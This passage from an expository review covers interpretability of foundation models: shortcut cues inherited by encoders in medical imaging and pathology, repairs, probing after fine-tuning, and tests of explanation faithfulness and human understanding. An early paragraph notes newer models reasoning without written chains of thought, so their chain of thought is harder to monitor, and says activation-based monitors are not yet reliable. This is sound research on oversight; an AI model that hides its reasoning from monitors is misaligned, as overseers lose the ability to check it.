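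The descriptions can also suggest causes that people wouldn't have thought to ask about. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian well before the reply began. This led the team to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. This data was stronger evidence than the descriptions.

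Interest in these tools is growing partly because written reasoning may be becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

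## Checking what each task inherits from the pretrained model

A single classifier that relies on the wrong cue affects only one task, but a shared encoder that represents the wrong cue too strongly can cause the same fault in every head trained on it, including future ones.

Suppose pretraining has given an encoder one feature that equals 10 when an image contains printed text and another that equals only 0.1 when it contains the shape of a fish. To raise a class score by 1, a classification head needs a weight of 0.1 on the text feature or 10 on the fish feature. Training the head usually includes a penalty on squared weights, which is 0.01 for text and 100 for the fish. If text happens to predict the class in the training images, the head will mostly use text, even if the fish would separate the classes just as well.

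Ordinary test accuracy may not reveal this, because test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same coincidences. Researchers call reliance on such coincidences a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. However, a head may give the cue little weight if the cue doesn't help with the task in its training data, so each task needs its own check.

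### A COVID-19 classifier that relied on printed text

PubMedCLIP is CLIP trained further on radiology images and captions. In a 2024 preprint, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its representation to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of the team work.

To imitate the shortage of data early in the pandemic, they combined two sources. All the COVID-19 cases came from a varied collection on GitHub, and most of the negative images came from a single hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative images equal weight, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its balanced accuracy on the GitHub images was only 75.2%, and it misclassified 40% of the GitHub negatives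 (10 of 25) as positive. With so few images, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%, but even 23% would be a serious problem.

Kauffmann and colleagues then used BiLRP, which attributes a similarity score to pairs of image regions, to find out why the encoder represented COVID-19 cases as similar. Much of the similarity came from printed annotations that appeared on both X-rays. This matters for the classifier because one can write its score as a sum of similarities to the training images:

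$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(z \cdot z_i) + \theta$$

Here $z$ is the new X-ray's representation, $z_i$ is that of training image $i$, and $\alpha_i$ and $\theta$ are learned. An X-ray whose annotations resemble those of the NIH images is more likely to be classified as negative. Attribution maps showed that the classifier used marks in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID-19. The GitHub negatives had different annotations, so they were often misclassified as positive.

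This case doesn't show how much the encoder contributed to the failure. In the combined data, anything that identifies an NIH image predicts a negative answer, so a network trained from scratch might have learned the same shortcut. Kauffmann and colleagues did not try a second encoder on these X-rays.

### Trucks, fish and the training method

They compared four ResNet-50 encoders on two ImageNet tasks, distinguishing 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. Besides CLIP, they tested SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching altered crops of the same image, and a network trained on ImageNet's labels.

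BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched them by the truck. In pictures of people holding fish, CLIP responded to the faces, SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to the bodies, and none of the three responded much to the fish. To measure the consequences, the team pasted a similar logo on all 400 truck test images and scored the fish pictures with and without people separately:

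| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The logo lowered CLIP's score by 4.5 points and the other encoders' scores by less than one. With the logo present, CLIP answered "garbage truck" in 55% of its errors, compared with under 15% for the other encoders.

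The fish result is weaker. Barlow Twins did much worse on pictures with people than without, but SimCLR did about equally badly on both, so the presence of people alone doesn't explain SimCLR's drop. The pattern of errors is better evidence. In over 70% of their errors on pictures with people, SimCLR and Barlow Twins assigned the fish to one of the six classes that people most often pose with, compared with 55% for the network trained on labels.

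Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the training method is a primary cause of these faults. Two crops from the middle of a photograph are likely to both include the person holding the fish, so a model can match them using features of the person alone. CLIP has to match images with captions, and printed text and faces often help with that. In both cases, training amplifies the features that help with matching and can suppress features that a later task needs. Training on more images of the same kind would not necessarily correct this.

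Comparing CLIP with the others doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because CLIP also learned from different images. The network trained on labels is a better comparison for SimCLR and Barlow Twins, because all three learned from ImageNet. The label-trained network responded mainly to the fish, so an encoder can learn fish features from those images. But its training labels included these fish classes, an advantage that no general-purpose encoder would have on a new task.

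### Removing the cue from the encoder

To repair CLIP, the team took an early layer and removed the feature maps that responded most strongly to text. They then built truck classifiers on the altered encoder.

| Feature maps removed | Original trucks | Trucks with logo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

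Removing 5 or 10 maps undid the damage with no visible loss in performance. Removing 20 made the classifier just as insensitive to the logo but lowered both scores by almost 4 points, so the gap between the two scores can't show that a repair has removed too much.

A similar repair worked for fine pixel noise, a cue that people would hardly notice. PatchCore detects manufacturing defects by comparing image patches through a frozen pretrained network. Its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85 when a better method of shrinking the images removed this noise. Blurring the input raised the score to 0.97 with the old method and 0.96 with the new one.

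Kauffmann and colleagues prefer to repair the encoder because otherwise people have to repair every head separately. But repairing the encoder also affects tasks where the cue is legitimate. An encoder that ignores text may be better at recognising trucks but worse at recognising street signs. The team tested the CLIP repair only on trucks and didn't try it on PubMedCLIP.

### Which hospital a slide came from

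The largest body of evidence on inherited cues comes from pathology. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, and encoders trained on microscope images represent these differences. If one hospital supplies mostly malignant samples, a head trained on the encoder's output can learn to predict malignancy from the features that identify that hospital.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, traced wrong answers back to this cue in ten encoders. They predicted the cancer type of each image patch from its nearest neighbours in the representation, then looked at which neighbours had caused the errors. If hospitals made no difference, a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the patch's own hospital. For an encoder called Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did.

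In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 20 encoders and found deficits in all of them. Their benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 tissue classes and 34 hospitals. BIFOLD reports that the hospital a patch came from could be predicted from its representation with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

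A probe that can predict the hospital from a representation doesn't show that a head will use that information. PathoROB's robustness index therefore measures whether tissue or hospital matters more for similarity. It counts each patch's nearest neighbours that have the same tissue class but come from a different hospital, and those that come from the same hospital but have a different tissue class. The index is the first count divided by the sum of the two, so 1 is best.

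On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node images, between 54% and 90% of patches had no neighbours of either sort, depending on the encoder. The index ignored these patches, and so compared encoders on different data. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, instead give every patch a score:

$$m = \frac{d_{\text{hospital}} - d_{\text{tissue}}}{d_{\text{hospital}} + d_{\text{tissue}}}$$

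Here $d_{\text{tissue}}$ is the average distance to the five nearest patches of the same tissue class from other hospitals, and $d_{\text{hospital}}$ is the average distance to the five nearest patches of a different class from the same hospital. If a tumour patch is 0.3 away from tumours elsewhere and 0.2 away from normal tissue in its own hospital, then $m = -0.1/0.5 = -0.2$, which means the hospital influences the patch's position more than the tissue class does.

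On Camelyon, the median score ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 across encoders. Even Virchow2, which tied for the highest median, scored zero or below on 12.9% of patches, and the worst encoder did so on 99.3%. A DINOv2 encoder trained on ordinary photographs had a higher median than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, although it was slightly worse at recognising tumours.

Grisi and colleagues also trained linear heads on data in which the hospital predicted the diagnosis more and more strongly. Encoders with higher median scores lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on hospitals in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 on new ones. The older index predicted the losses about as well, so the main advantage of the new score is that it identifies individual patches at risk. Both measures need hospital labels and can't reveal a cue that nobody suspects.

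### Corrections for hospital signatures

The traditional correction is to adjust the colours of all slides to a common standard. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* found in 2024 that this did not remove the hospital signatures. Kömen and colleagues found that correcting the representations afterwards reduces but does not eliminate the risk of errors.

In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the encoders themselves. This raised the average robustness index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. Average performance also improved slightly. For example, the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. The researchers report no overall trade-off, but some encoders got slightly worse on some tests, and one, Phikon, still scored only 0.24 on Camelyon. They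 also acknowledge that the index doesn't measure accuracy at a new hospital.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to train a small adapter and leave the original weights unchanged. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues did this with strongly altered images in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* (2026) and found fewer traces of the source dataset. One can also correct the head's training data. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a 2026 study of soft-tissue tumours, several encoders performed well on new stains and scanners, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

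Choosing a larger encoder is a less dependable remedy. BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data were among the best on PathoROB. But *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) found that robustness to distortions such as noise and stain changes levelled off beyond roughly 300 to 600 million parameters. The two studies measured different kinds of robustness, and neither varied model size while keeping the training data fixed.

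### What still holds after fine-tuning

A probe trained on the base model can fail after fine-tuning either because the information is gone or because it has moved to another direction. To tell which, one can run the old probe on the tuned model and also train a new one there. Suppose a probe for water was 95% accurate on the base model. If it scores 60% on the tuned model and a new probe scores 94%, the information has moved. If the new probe does no better than guessing, a linear probe can no longer recover the information.

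Faults can also survive fine-tuning. PubMedCLIP was fine-tuned from CLIP, and both models relied on text printed in images. But the fine-tuning used the same kind of image-caption matching as CLIP's original training, so PubMedCLIP may have inherited the fault or learned it again.

Training a sparse autoencoder on each version of the model and looking for features without a counterpart can greatly exaggerate how much the model changed, because even separate training runs on the same model find different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that separate runs on one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features.

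*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) avoids this problem by applying the base model's autoencoder, unchanged, to versions of Gemma 3 1B fine-tuned on four tasks, so any difference in feature activations comes from the model. But a fixed autoencoder has no features for patterns the model learned during fine-tuning. Such patterns may increase the reconstruction error or activate old features whose labels no longer fit.

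The reconstruction is therefore worth checking before interpreting any feature. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) did this for pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. Before pruning, the autoencoder for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variation unexplained. After half of the model's weights were removed, the same autoencoder left 2.4% unexplained with one pruning method and 7.7% with another. The second method also reduced the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5. Fine-tuning changes weights differently, so these figures don't apply to it, but the same two measurements would show whether the old autoencoder still fits the fine-tuned model.

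Circuits, the sets of connected parts that carry out a particular computation, depend on how later layers use earlier ones. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connected the early layers of one image encoder to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. Even when the features matched almost exactly at the connection, the final features could differ considerably, especially if the connection came early. Small changes from fine-tuning could grow in later layers in the same way. Even if a circuit's parts look the same after fine-tuning, one has to repeat the removal or patching experiments on the tuned model to check that the circuit still works the same way.

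Comparing a model before and after tuning can still be informative if the inputs and the measure stay the same. Filiot and colleagues grouped Phikon-v2's representations of Camelyon patches into clusters, then measured how well the clusters matched the hospital each patch came from and whether it contained cancer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fine-tuning lowered agreement with the hospital from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised agreement with the presence of cancer from 0.00 to 0.67, even though it used no images from the five hospitals that supplied the patches.

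They also compared layers in another encoder, H-Optimus-0, and conclude that correcting only the final representation would remove just part of the problem. Changing the scanner seemed to shift all patches in that representation by a similar amount, which one might be able to subtract. But the scanner also affected earlier layers, where the tuned model reached a given level of matching the same tissue across scanners about eight layers before the base model did. Neither comparison shows that a particular diagnosis depends less on the hospital, which requires testing the heads.

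### An audit in five steps

Suppose a hospital wants to use one X-ray encoder to detect pneumonia, fractures and misplaced tubes.

1. Compare subgroups. For each task, report false positives and false negatives separately for every scanner, hospital and patient group, along with the number of images. With 200 negatives in a group, a false-positive rate of 10% is uncertain by about 4 points either way. If nobody recorded where the images came from, cluster the representations and keep whole clusters out of training. Yajnik and colleagues found that testing on such clusters lowered average AUC by 0.02 to 0.23, depending on the dataset. The largest drop arose partly because the ordinary split had put images from the same patients in both training and test data.

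2. Explain similarities. Run BiLRP, or another pairwise method that suits the encoder, on pairs of images that the encoder represents as similar. Include pairs with the same diagnosis from different hospitals and pairs with different diagnoses from the same hospital. This step can reveal cues that nobody thought to record, such as printed text.

3. Test with the suspected cue added and removed. Put the same annotation on every test image, then erase all annotations, and count how many predictions change and towards which answer. Add an equally large meaningless mark as a control. For cues that are hard to edit, such as a scanner's signature, use generated images or train heads on data in which the scanner predicts the diagnosis to varying degrees, and test them on balanced data.

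4. Repair the fault. If only one head relies on the cue, rebalancing that head's training data may be enough. If several do, remove the responsible feature maps or fine-tune the encoder, and choose the strength of the repair on images that are not in the final test set.

5. Retest on several tasks. Retrain the heads and repeat the first three steps for all of them, comparing accuracy on the original images as well as on the altered ones. Train a new probe for the cue as well. Include at least one task that needs the cue. A head that checks whether an X-ray carries the correct left or right marker, for example, has to read printed text, and may need the unrepaired encoder.

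## Judging whether an explanation is faithful and understandable

An audit depends on the quality of its explanations. If an attribution map wrongly identifies printed text as the cause of a model's errors, a hospital will remove the text and leave the real fault in place. Explanations therefore need to be tested for whether they describe the model accurately and whether people can understand them.

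### Five properties of a good explanation

Kazmierczak and colleagues took 17 published lists of what an explanation should achieve and sorted their entries into five properties. They also assigned more than 50 existing measures to these properties. The table gives one measure for each property and a worthless explanation that would score well on that measure.

| Property | Meaning | Example of a measure | Worthless explanation that could score well |
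|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | The explanation reflects how the model works | Deletion: how fast the model's score falls as one hides the top-ranked parts | A ranking that starts with the parts whose absence looks strangest to the model |
| Robustness | Small changes to the input don't upset the explanation | Max-Sensitivity: the largest change in the explanation under small changes to the input | The same map for every image |
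| Complexity | The explanation is simple but informative | Entropy of the attribution shares | All the weight on one arbitrary pixel |
| Generalizability | The method works on many models | Parameter randomization: how much the explanation changes when the weights become random | Fresh random noise each time |
| Objectiveness | People agree about the explanation | BLEU: word overlap with explanations that people wrote | Human reasons that the model didn't use |

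Suppose an attribution divides a score among four image regions. Its complexity, measured by entropy, is 0.94 if the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and 1.39 if they are equal. The uneven attribution is simpler to report, but it is wrong if the model used all four regions equally. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that satisfying one property can mean giving up some of another.

Some of the assignments are debatable, so it is safer to judge a measure by what it computes than by the heading it appears under. Kazmierczak and colleagues list FID and LPIPS, the two image-quality scores for counterfactuals, under trustworthiness, although neither formula includes the model being explained. They list parameter randomization under generalizability, but Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count it among the tests of faithfulness.

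Objectiveness depends on human judgement, so most of its measures need data that people have labelled. Measures of the other four criteria need only the model and the explanation.

### Deleting the important parts

The deletion test works for any explanation that ranks parts of an input:

1. Rank the parts from most to least important, according to the explanation.
2. Choose what will replace a hidden part, such as grey or a blurred copy.
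3. Hide the top-ranked part, run the model, and record its score for the class it originally predicted.
4. Hide the next part as well, and continue until nothing is visible.
5. Compute the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area means that the score fell sooner, so the ranking was better.
6. Repeat with random rankings to see how quickly the score falls anyway.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a duck. Explanation A ranks the water first, then the head, body and sky. Explanation B ranks the head first, then the body, water and sky.

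| Parts hidden | Duck probability, order A | Duck probability, order B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Area under the curve | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Most people would prefer B because it explains the label "duck" by pointing to the duck. A scores better on the test because this classifier depends heavily on the water. A related test, insertion, starts with everything hidden and reveals the top-ranked parts first, so a larger area under the curve is better.

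The areas can only be compared between explanations of the same model and image. If a classifier recognises ducks by either the bill or the feet, hiding one of them changes nothing, so the curve stays high at first even with a perfect ranking. A classifier that needs both would produce a much smaller area with an equally good ranking.

The main objection to deletion is that the altered images are unlike anything the model was trained on. Painting half a photograph grey may lower the duck score just by making the image look strange. In the example, if the water covers most of the picture, some of the drop from 0.9 to 0.4 would be due to the large grey patch. Hiding an equally large area elsewhere gives an idea of how much. One can also repeat the test with a different replacement. If A does better with grey and B does better with blur, the test is inconclusive. With vision transformers, one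 can instead leave out the vectors for the hidden squares, but the encoder may not have seen images with missing squares in training either.

Retraining more thoroughly addresses the objection that images with hidden parts are unfamiliar to the model. One hides the top-ranked parts in all the training images, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures how far its accuracy falls. The new model has been trained on images with gaps, but it may rely on different features from the original. If the water is hidden, it may learn to recognise birds by their bills, and its accuracy may hardly fall even though the original classifier depended on water. Retraining therefore measures how much information about the class the hidden parts contain. With a frozen encoder, retraining only the head takes little compute, but the encoder still has to process unfamiliar images.

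### Replacing the weights with random numbers

An explanation of what a model has learned should change if the model forgets it. The parameter-randomization test, from a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, checks this:

1. Compute an attribution map for the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
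4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original, for example by the correlation between their pixel rankings.

If the maps still look alike at the end, they can't depend much on anything the model learned. An edge detector is an extreme case because it draws the same crisp outline of the duck for every model, yet many people would accept that outline as an explanation. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites Adebayo and colleagues' finding that some widely used attribution methods were independent of both the model and the data.

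Some similarity between the attribution maps of different networks is unavoidable. Gradient times input, for example, gives black pixels an attribution of zero whatever the weights are. Comparing the maps of two random networks shows how much similarity comes from the image and the architecture alone.

With a frozen encoder, the first step is especially informative because it randomizes only the head. If the map stays the same, it may reflect the image or the encoder, but it can't explain the head's prediction. Attention rollout fails this step because it never uses the head's weights.

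Passing a weight-randomization test is only a minimum requirement for an explanation map. Nearly any map that is sensitive to the model's weights will change when they are randomized, including one that exaggerates the wrong parts of the image.

Deletion, retraining and randomization tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. Moshkovitz and colleagues trace many disputes about faithfulness to this. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* also warns that scores from different faithfulness measures can vary drastically. Calling an explanation faithful therefore means little without naming the test. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that tests on older networks such as ResNet-50 may have favoured those networks, so a good result on them needs to be repeated on a transformer.

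### How often anyone checks

Kazmierczak and colleagues found quantitative results for only 36% of the methods they surveyed. An earlier review of explainability research by Nauta and colleagues, which mostly predates methods built on foundation models, found them in about 58% of papers. The two reviews cover different kinds of papers, so the difference doesn't prove that standards have fallen. Part of the difference may arise because foundation models produce many kinds of explanations, including sentences, concept scores and edited images, which can't all be evaluated with the same measure.

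Some types of explanation are evaluated quantitatively more often than others. Papers on written rationales usually report numbers, though mostly plausibility scores such as BLEU, while papers on concept bottleneck models often show only selected examples.

Moshkovitz and colleagues examined what 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, claim to do. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, and about some papers from CVPR, a computer-vision conference, for comparison.

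| Claim in the paper | NeurIPS 2023 | NeurIPS 2024 | Average of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | CVPR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main contribution is a new method | 75% | 80% | 77% | 77% |
| Experiments test faithfulness | 49% | 52% | 56% | 62% |
| The paper proposes a new measure | 19% | 16% | 17% | 12% |
| The paper includes a user study | 11% | 11% | 11% | 19% |
| The paper formally defines explainability | 7% | 7% | 11% | 0% |

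These counts are based on what papers claim, and a paper that claims to test faithfulness may do it badly. The team checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The CVPR percentages are all multiples of one twenty-sixth, so they are probably based on only 26 papers. But user studies are similarly rare at all the machine-learning conferences, and too rare for a moderate error rate to explain.

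Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people, mostly academics, who had used post-hoc explanation methods. Attribution was the most popular type, used by 71%, and respondents named 16 attribution techniques. More people chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (53%) or popular (47%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%). Nearly a quarter had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, including 15% who assumed they were correct because they matched their expectations. These 15% were treating plausibility as evidence of faithfulness. And 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

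Even so, 76% of respondents found the explanations moderately or very helpful. People who had good experiences may have been more likely to respond, and because nobody tested whether the explanations were correct, a respondent could easily have found a wrong one helpful.

### Explanations that could turn out wrong

Two papers from 2026 propose judging explanations by their consequences. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about how a model works should be reproducible, predictive and falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could prove them wrong.

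A model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish has to choose a masculine or feminine article. Suppose that in its training text, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine article might detect doctors, which would suggest a bias, or men, which would be harmless. Both descriptions fit the training text equally well, but they predict different behavior for a female doctor or a male nurse, so a few new sentences could rule one of them out. A heatmap presented without such a prediction can't be proved wrong, because any pattern would be compatible with the explanation.

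Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of them meets all three. The team rated the methods by overall judgement, without stating a scoring procedure, and the ratings depend on how people use a method. For example, a plain attention map doesn't predict anything, but the claim that one attention head handles locations gives a prediction, which Gandelsman and colleagues tested by removing the heads. Sparse autoencoders got a "no" on reproducibility, but the share of features that recurred in a second run varied widely between encoders.

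Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability work instead by whether it is actionable, meaning that it leads people to make decisions outside interpretability research that they wouldn't otherwise have made, such as removing harmful training data or overriding a diagnosis. They ask researchers to compare their methods with simpler ways to get the same result. If steering a model through its internal features works no better than rewording the prompt or fine-tuning, the explanation has added little practical value. They cite a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often did better than steering.

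They also recommend checking that an intervention doesn't change unrelated behaviour and that the finding holds for other models. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

Some researchers object that nobody can predict which basic findings will be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and don't require every study to be actionable. A more serious problem is that an action can succeed for the wrong reason. Deleting a feature named "watermark" might improve a classifier because the deletion also removed something else, in which case the improvement would justify the deletion without showing that the feature was named correctly.

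Faithful explanations can also be useless. In an example from Moshkovitz and colleagues, an attribution map correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. If the radiologist had already found the lesion, the map doesn't help with the diagnosis or with deciding what to do next. A counterfactual showing that a loan applicant would be approved if they were younger may describe the decision boundary perfectly, but the applicant can't act on it. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore want more studies that measure whether explanations improve people's work, as do Orgad and colleagues, who cite earlier evidence that explanations don't reliably do so.

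### Can people tell where a feature fires?

A faithful explanation may not be understandable, because a direction in an encoder may drive a prediction without matching anything a person can recognise. Colin and colleagues measured how well people understand directions in six vision transformers: two trained with labels, and the foundation models CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3.

They recruited about 440 people online and kept the 377 who passed quality checks, which left about 13,400 responses. To choose comparable features, they used the same 559 ImageNet photographs for every model, each from a different broad category. For each photograph, they took the three sparse autoencoder features that mattered most to a linear head's prediction. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

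Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a feature, heatmaps showing where it fires in them, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. They then either clicked where they thought the feature would fire in a new photograph, or described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Colin and colleagues scored each click against a heatmap of the new photograph. If $p$ is the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ is the corresponding share for the map's average value, then a click on an above-average pixel scores

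$$s = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu}$$

Suppose a feature fires in a small area, so that 70% of the pixels are below average, and someone clicks on a pixel hotter than 85% of the others. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.3 = 0.75, or 75 on the scale used here. A similar formula gives scores from 0 to 50. Because a click on an average pixel always scores 50, features that fire in small and large areas can be scored on the same scale.

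They evaluated the descriptions in two ways. One was the cosine similarity, according to CLIP, between a description and the parts of the nine images where the feature fires most. Mismatched pairs averaged 0.19. The other was how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were, according to a text encoder. These are the median scores for pointing and descriptions, with the average confidence:

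| Encoder | Pointing | Match between description and images | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

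The four foundation models are in the same size class as ViT-B but scored lower on pointing and on both measures of the descriptions. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they pointed to them least accurately and agreed least about what they were. Asking users whether they understand an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

The size of the gap depends on how the heatmaps are made. The main heatmaps came from RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records the effect. Scoring the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method reduced ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model from 6.3 points to 1.4, and DINOv3 and CLIP overtook ViT-S. DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed well behind, so the evidence against those two is much stronger.

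The description scores also depend on the scoring model. Six other vision-language models all ranked the label-trained ViT-B first among encoders of its size and SigLIP last, but CLIP's rank was less stable. CLIP fell behind both DINO encoders when BLIP was the scorer.

### What goes with understandable features

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and performance on three tasks. For pointing, the correlation was −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy, −0.54 with segmentation (labelling every pixel), and 0.12 with grouping the parts of an object. They conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent. But with six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. The correlation between segmentation and the match of descriptions was −0.77, just short of that threshold. The data are compatible with both no relation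 and a sizeable trade-off.

One of two other properties that did correlate with the scores was how closely an encoder's similarities between broad categories match people's. For example, people consider a buffalo more similar to a spider than to grass. The correlation with pointing was about 0.84 on one dataset and 0.71 on a second, where it was not significant. Agreement with people about fine differences, such as between two species of butterfly, didn't correlate with the scores.

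The stronger correlation was with locality, meaning how far a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. If a heatmap has $n$ values $x_i$, its locality is

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_i |x_i| \,\big/ \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

For a map of four squares, locality is 0 for (1, 1, 1, 1), 0.59 for (1, 1, 0, 0), and 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0). When averaged over each encoder's features, locality correlated with pointing at 0.91, with the match between descriptions and images at 0.99, and with agreement between people at 0.82.

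This makes sense, because people can more easily name what a heatmap highlights when it covers a beak than when it covers half the scene. Some of the correlation may come from the method, since the same kind of heatmap was used to measure locality, score the clicks and determine which image parts the descriptions had to match. But using whole images for the descriptions barely changed their scores, and agreement between people was scored without heatmaps.

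Colin and colleagues consider DINOv3 encouraging because its training explicitly promotes local features and it scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on pointing. The two encoders also differ in other ways, so confirming the cause would require a comparison that changes only the training objective.

### The trouble with forced choices

Earlier studies used a different task. Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then picked which of two new images activates it strongly. Guessing should give 50% accuracy.

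Colin and colleagues repeated this task after replacing the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little about the unit. Participants still picked the right image in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% of 1,840 trials for a ViT-B/32. They could choose by elimination without knowing what the unit detects. For example, if the weakly activating images all show corn, the answer is probably the new image without corn.

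A previous study had reported 83% for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the measured baselines leaves 23 points for the ResNet and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses the ranking. But dividing each gain by the largest gain possible, 40 points for the ResNet and 46.4 for the transformer, gives 57.5% and 56.9%, which is practically a tie. Under either correction, the original 3-point lead doesn't support a claim that the ResNet is easier to understand. Studies that use a forced-choice task should therefore measure its baseline for each model.

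### How far the human results go

Six encoders are too few to separate properties that occur together. Five of them are also about the same size, so the ranking could change for larger models. Colin and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

The study doesn't discuss a possible bias towards the label-trained encoders. It used ImageNet photographs both to train the sparse autoencoders and to test people, and it selected features by their importance for ImageNet classes. An encoder trained to tell those classes apart is likely to develop features for the objects in them. CLIP may have equally clear features for logos or printed words, but these matter less for ImageNet classes and so would rarely be selected. Repeating the study with street scenes or satellite images, and heads trained for them, would show whether the gap is general.

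The participants were also ordinary internet users. A pathologist might recognise a tissue type in a feature that these participants would call a purple blur. The study didn't test whether participants could catch a classifier's mistakes, which takes more than predicting where a feature fires.

In the pilot, which used 80 DINOv2 neurons as the reference, fully testing a random 30 of them gave estimates that varied by 1.4 points. Keeping all 80 but showing only one image per neuron, in three trials, gave estimates that varied by 2.8 points. Colin and colleagues concluded that a fixed budget is better spent on many features than on many repetitions for each. Participants in the main study were paid \$2.95 each, about \$1,300 in total, so the cost of recruiting people online is not a convincing reason to skip user studies.

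### What three surveys leave open

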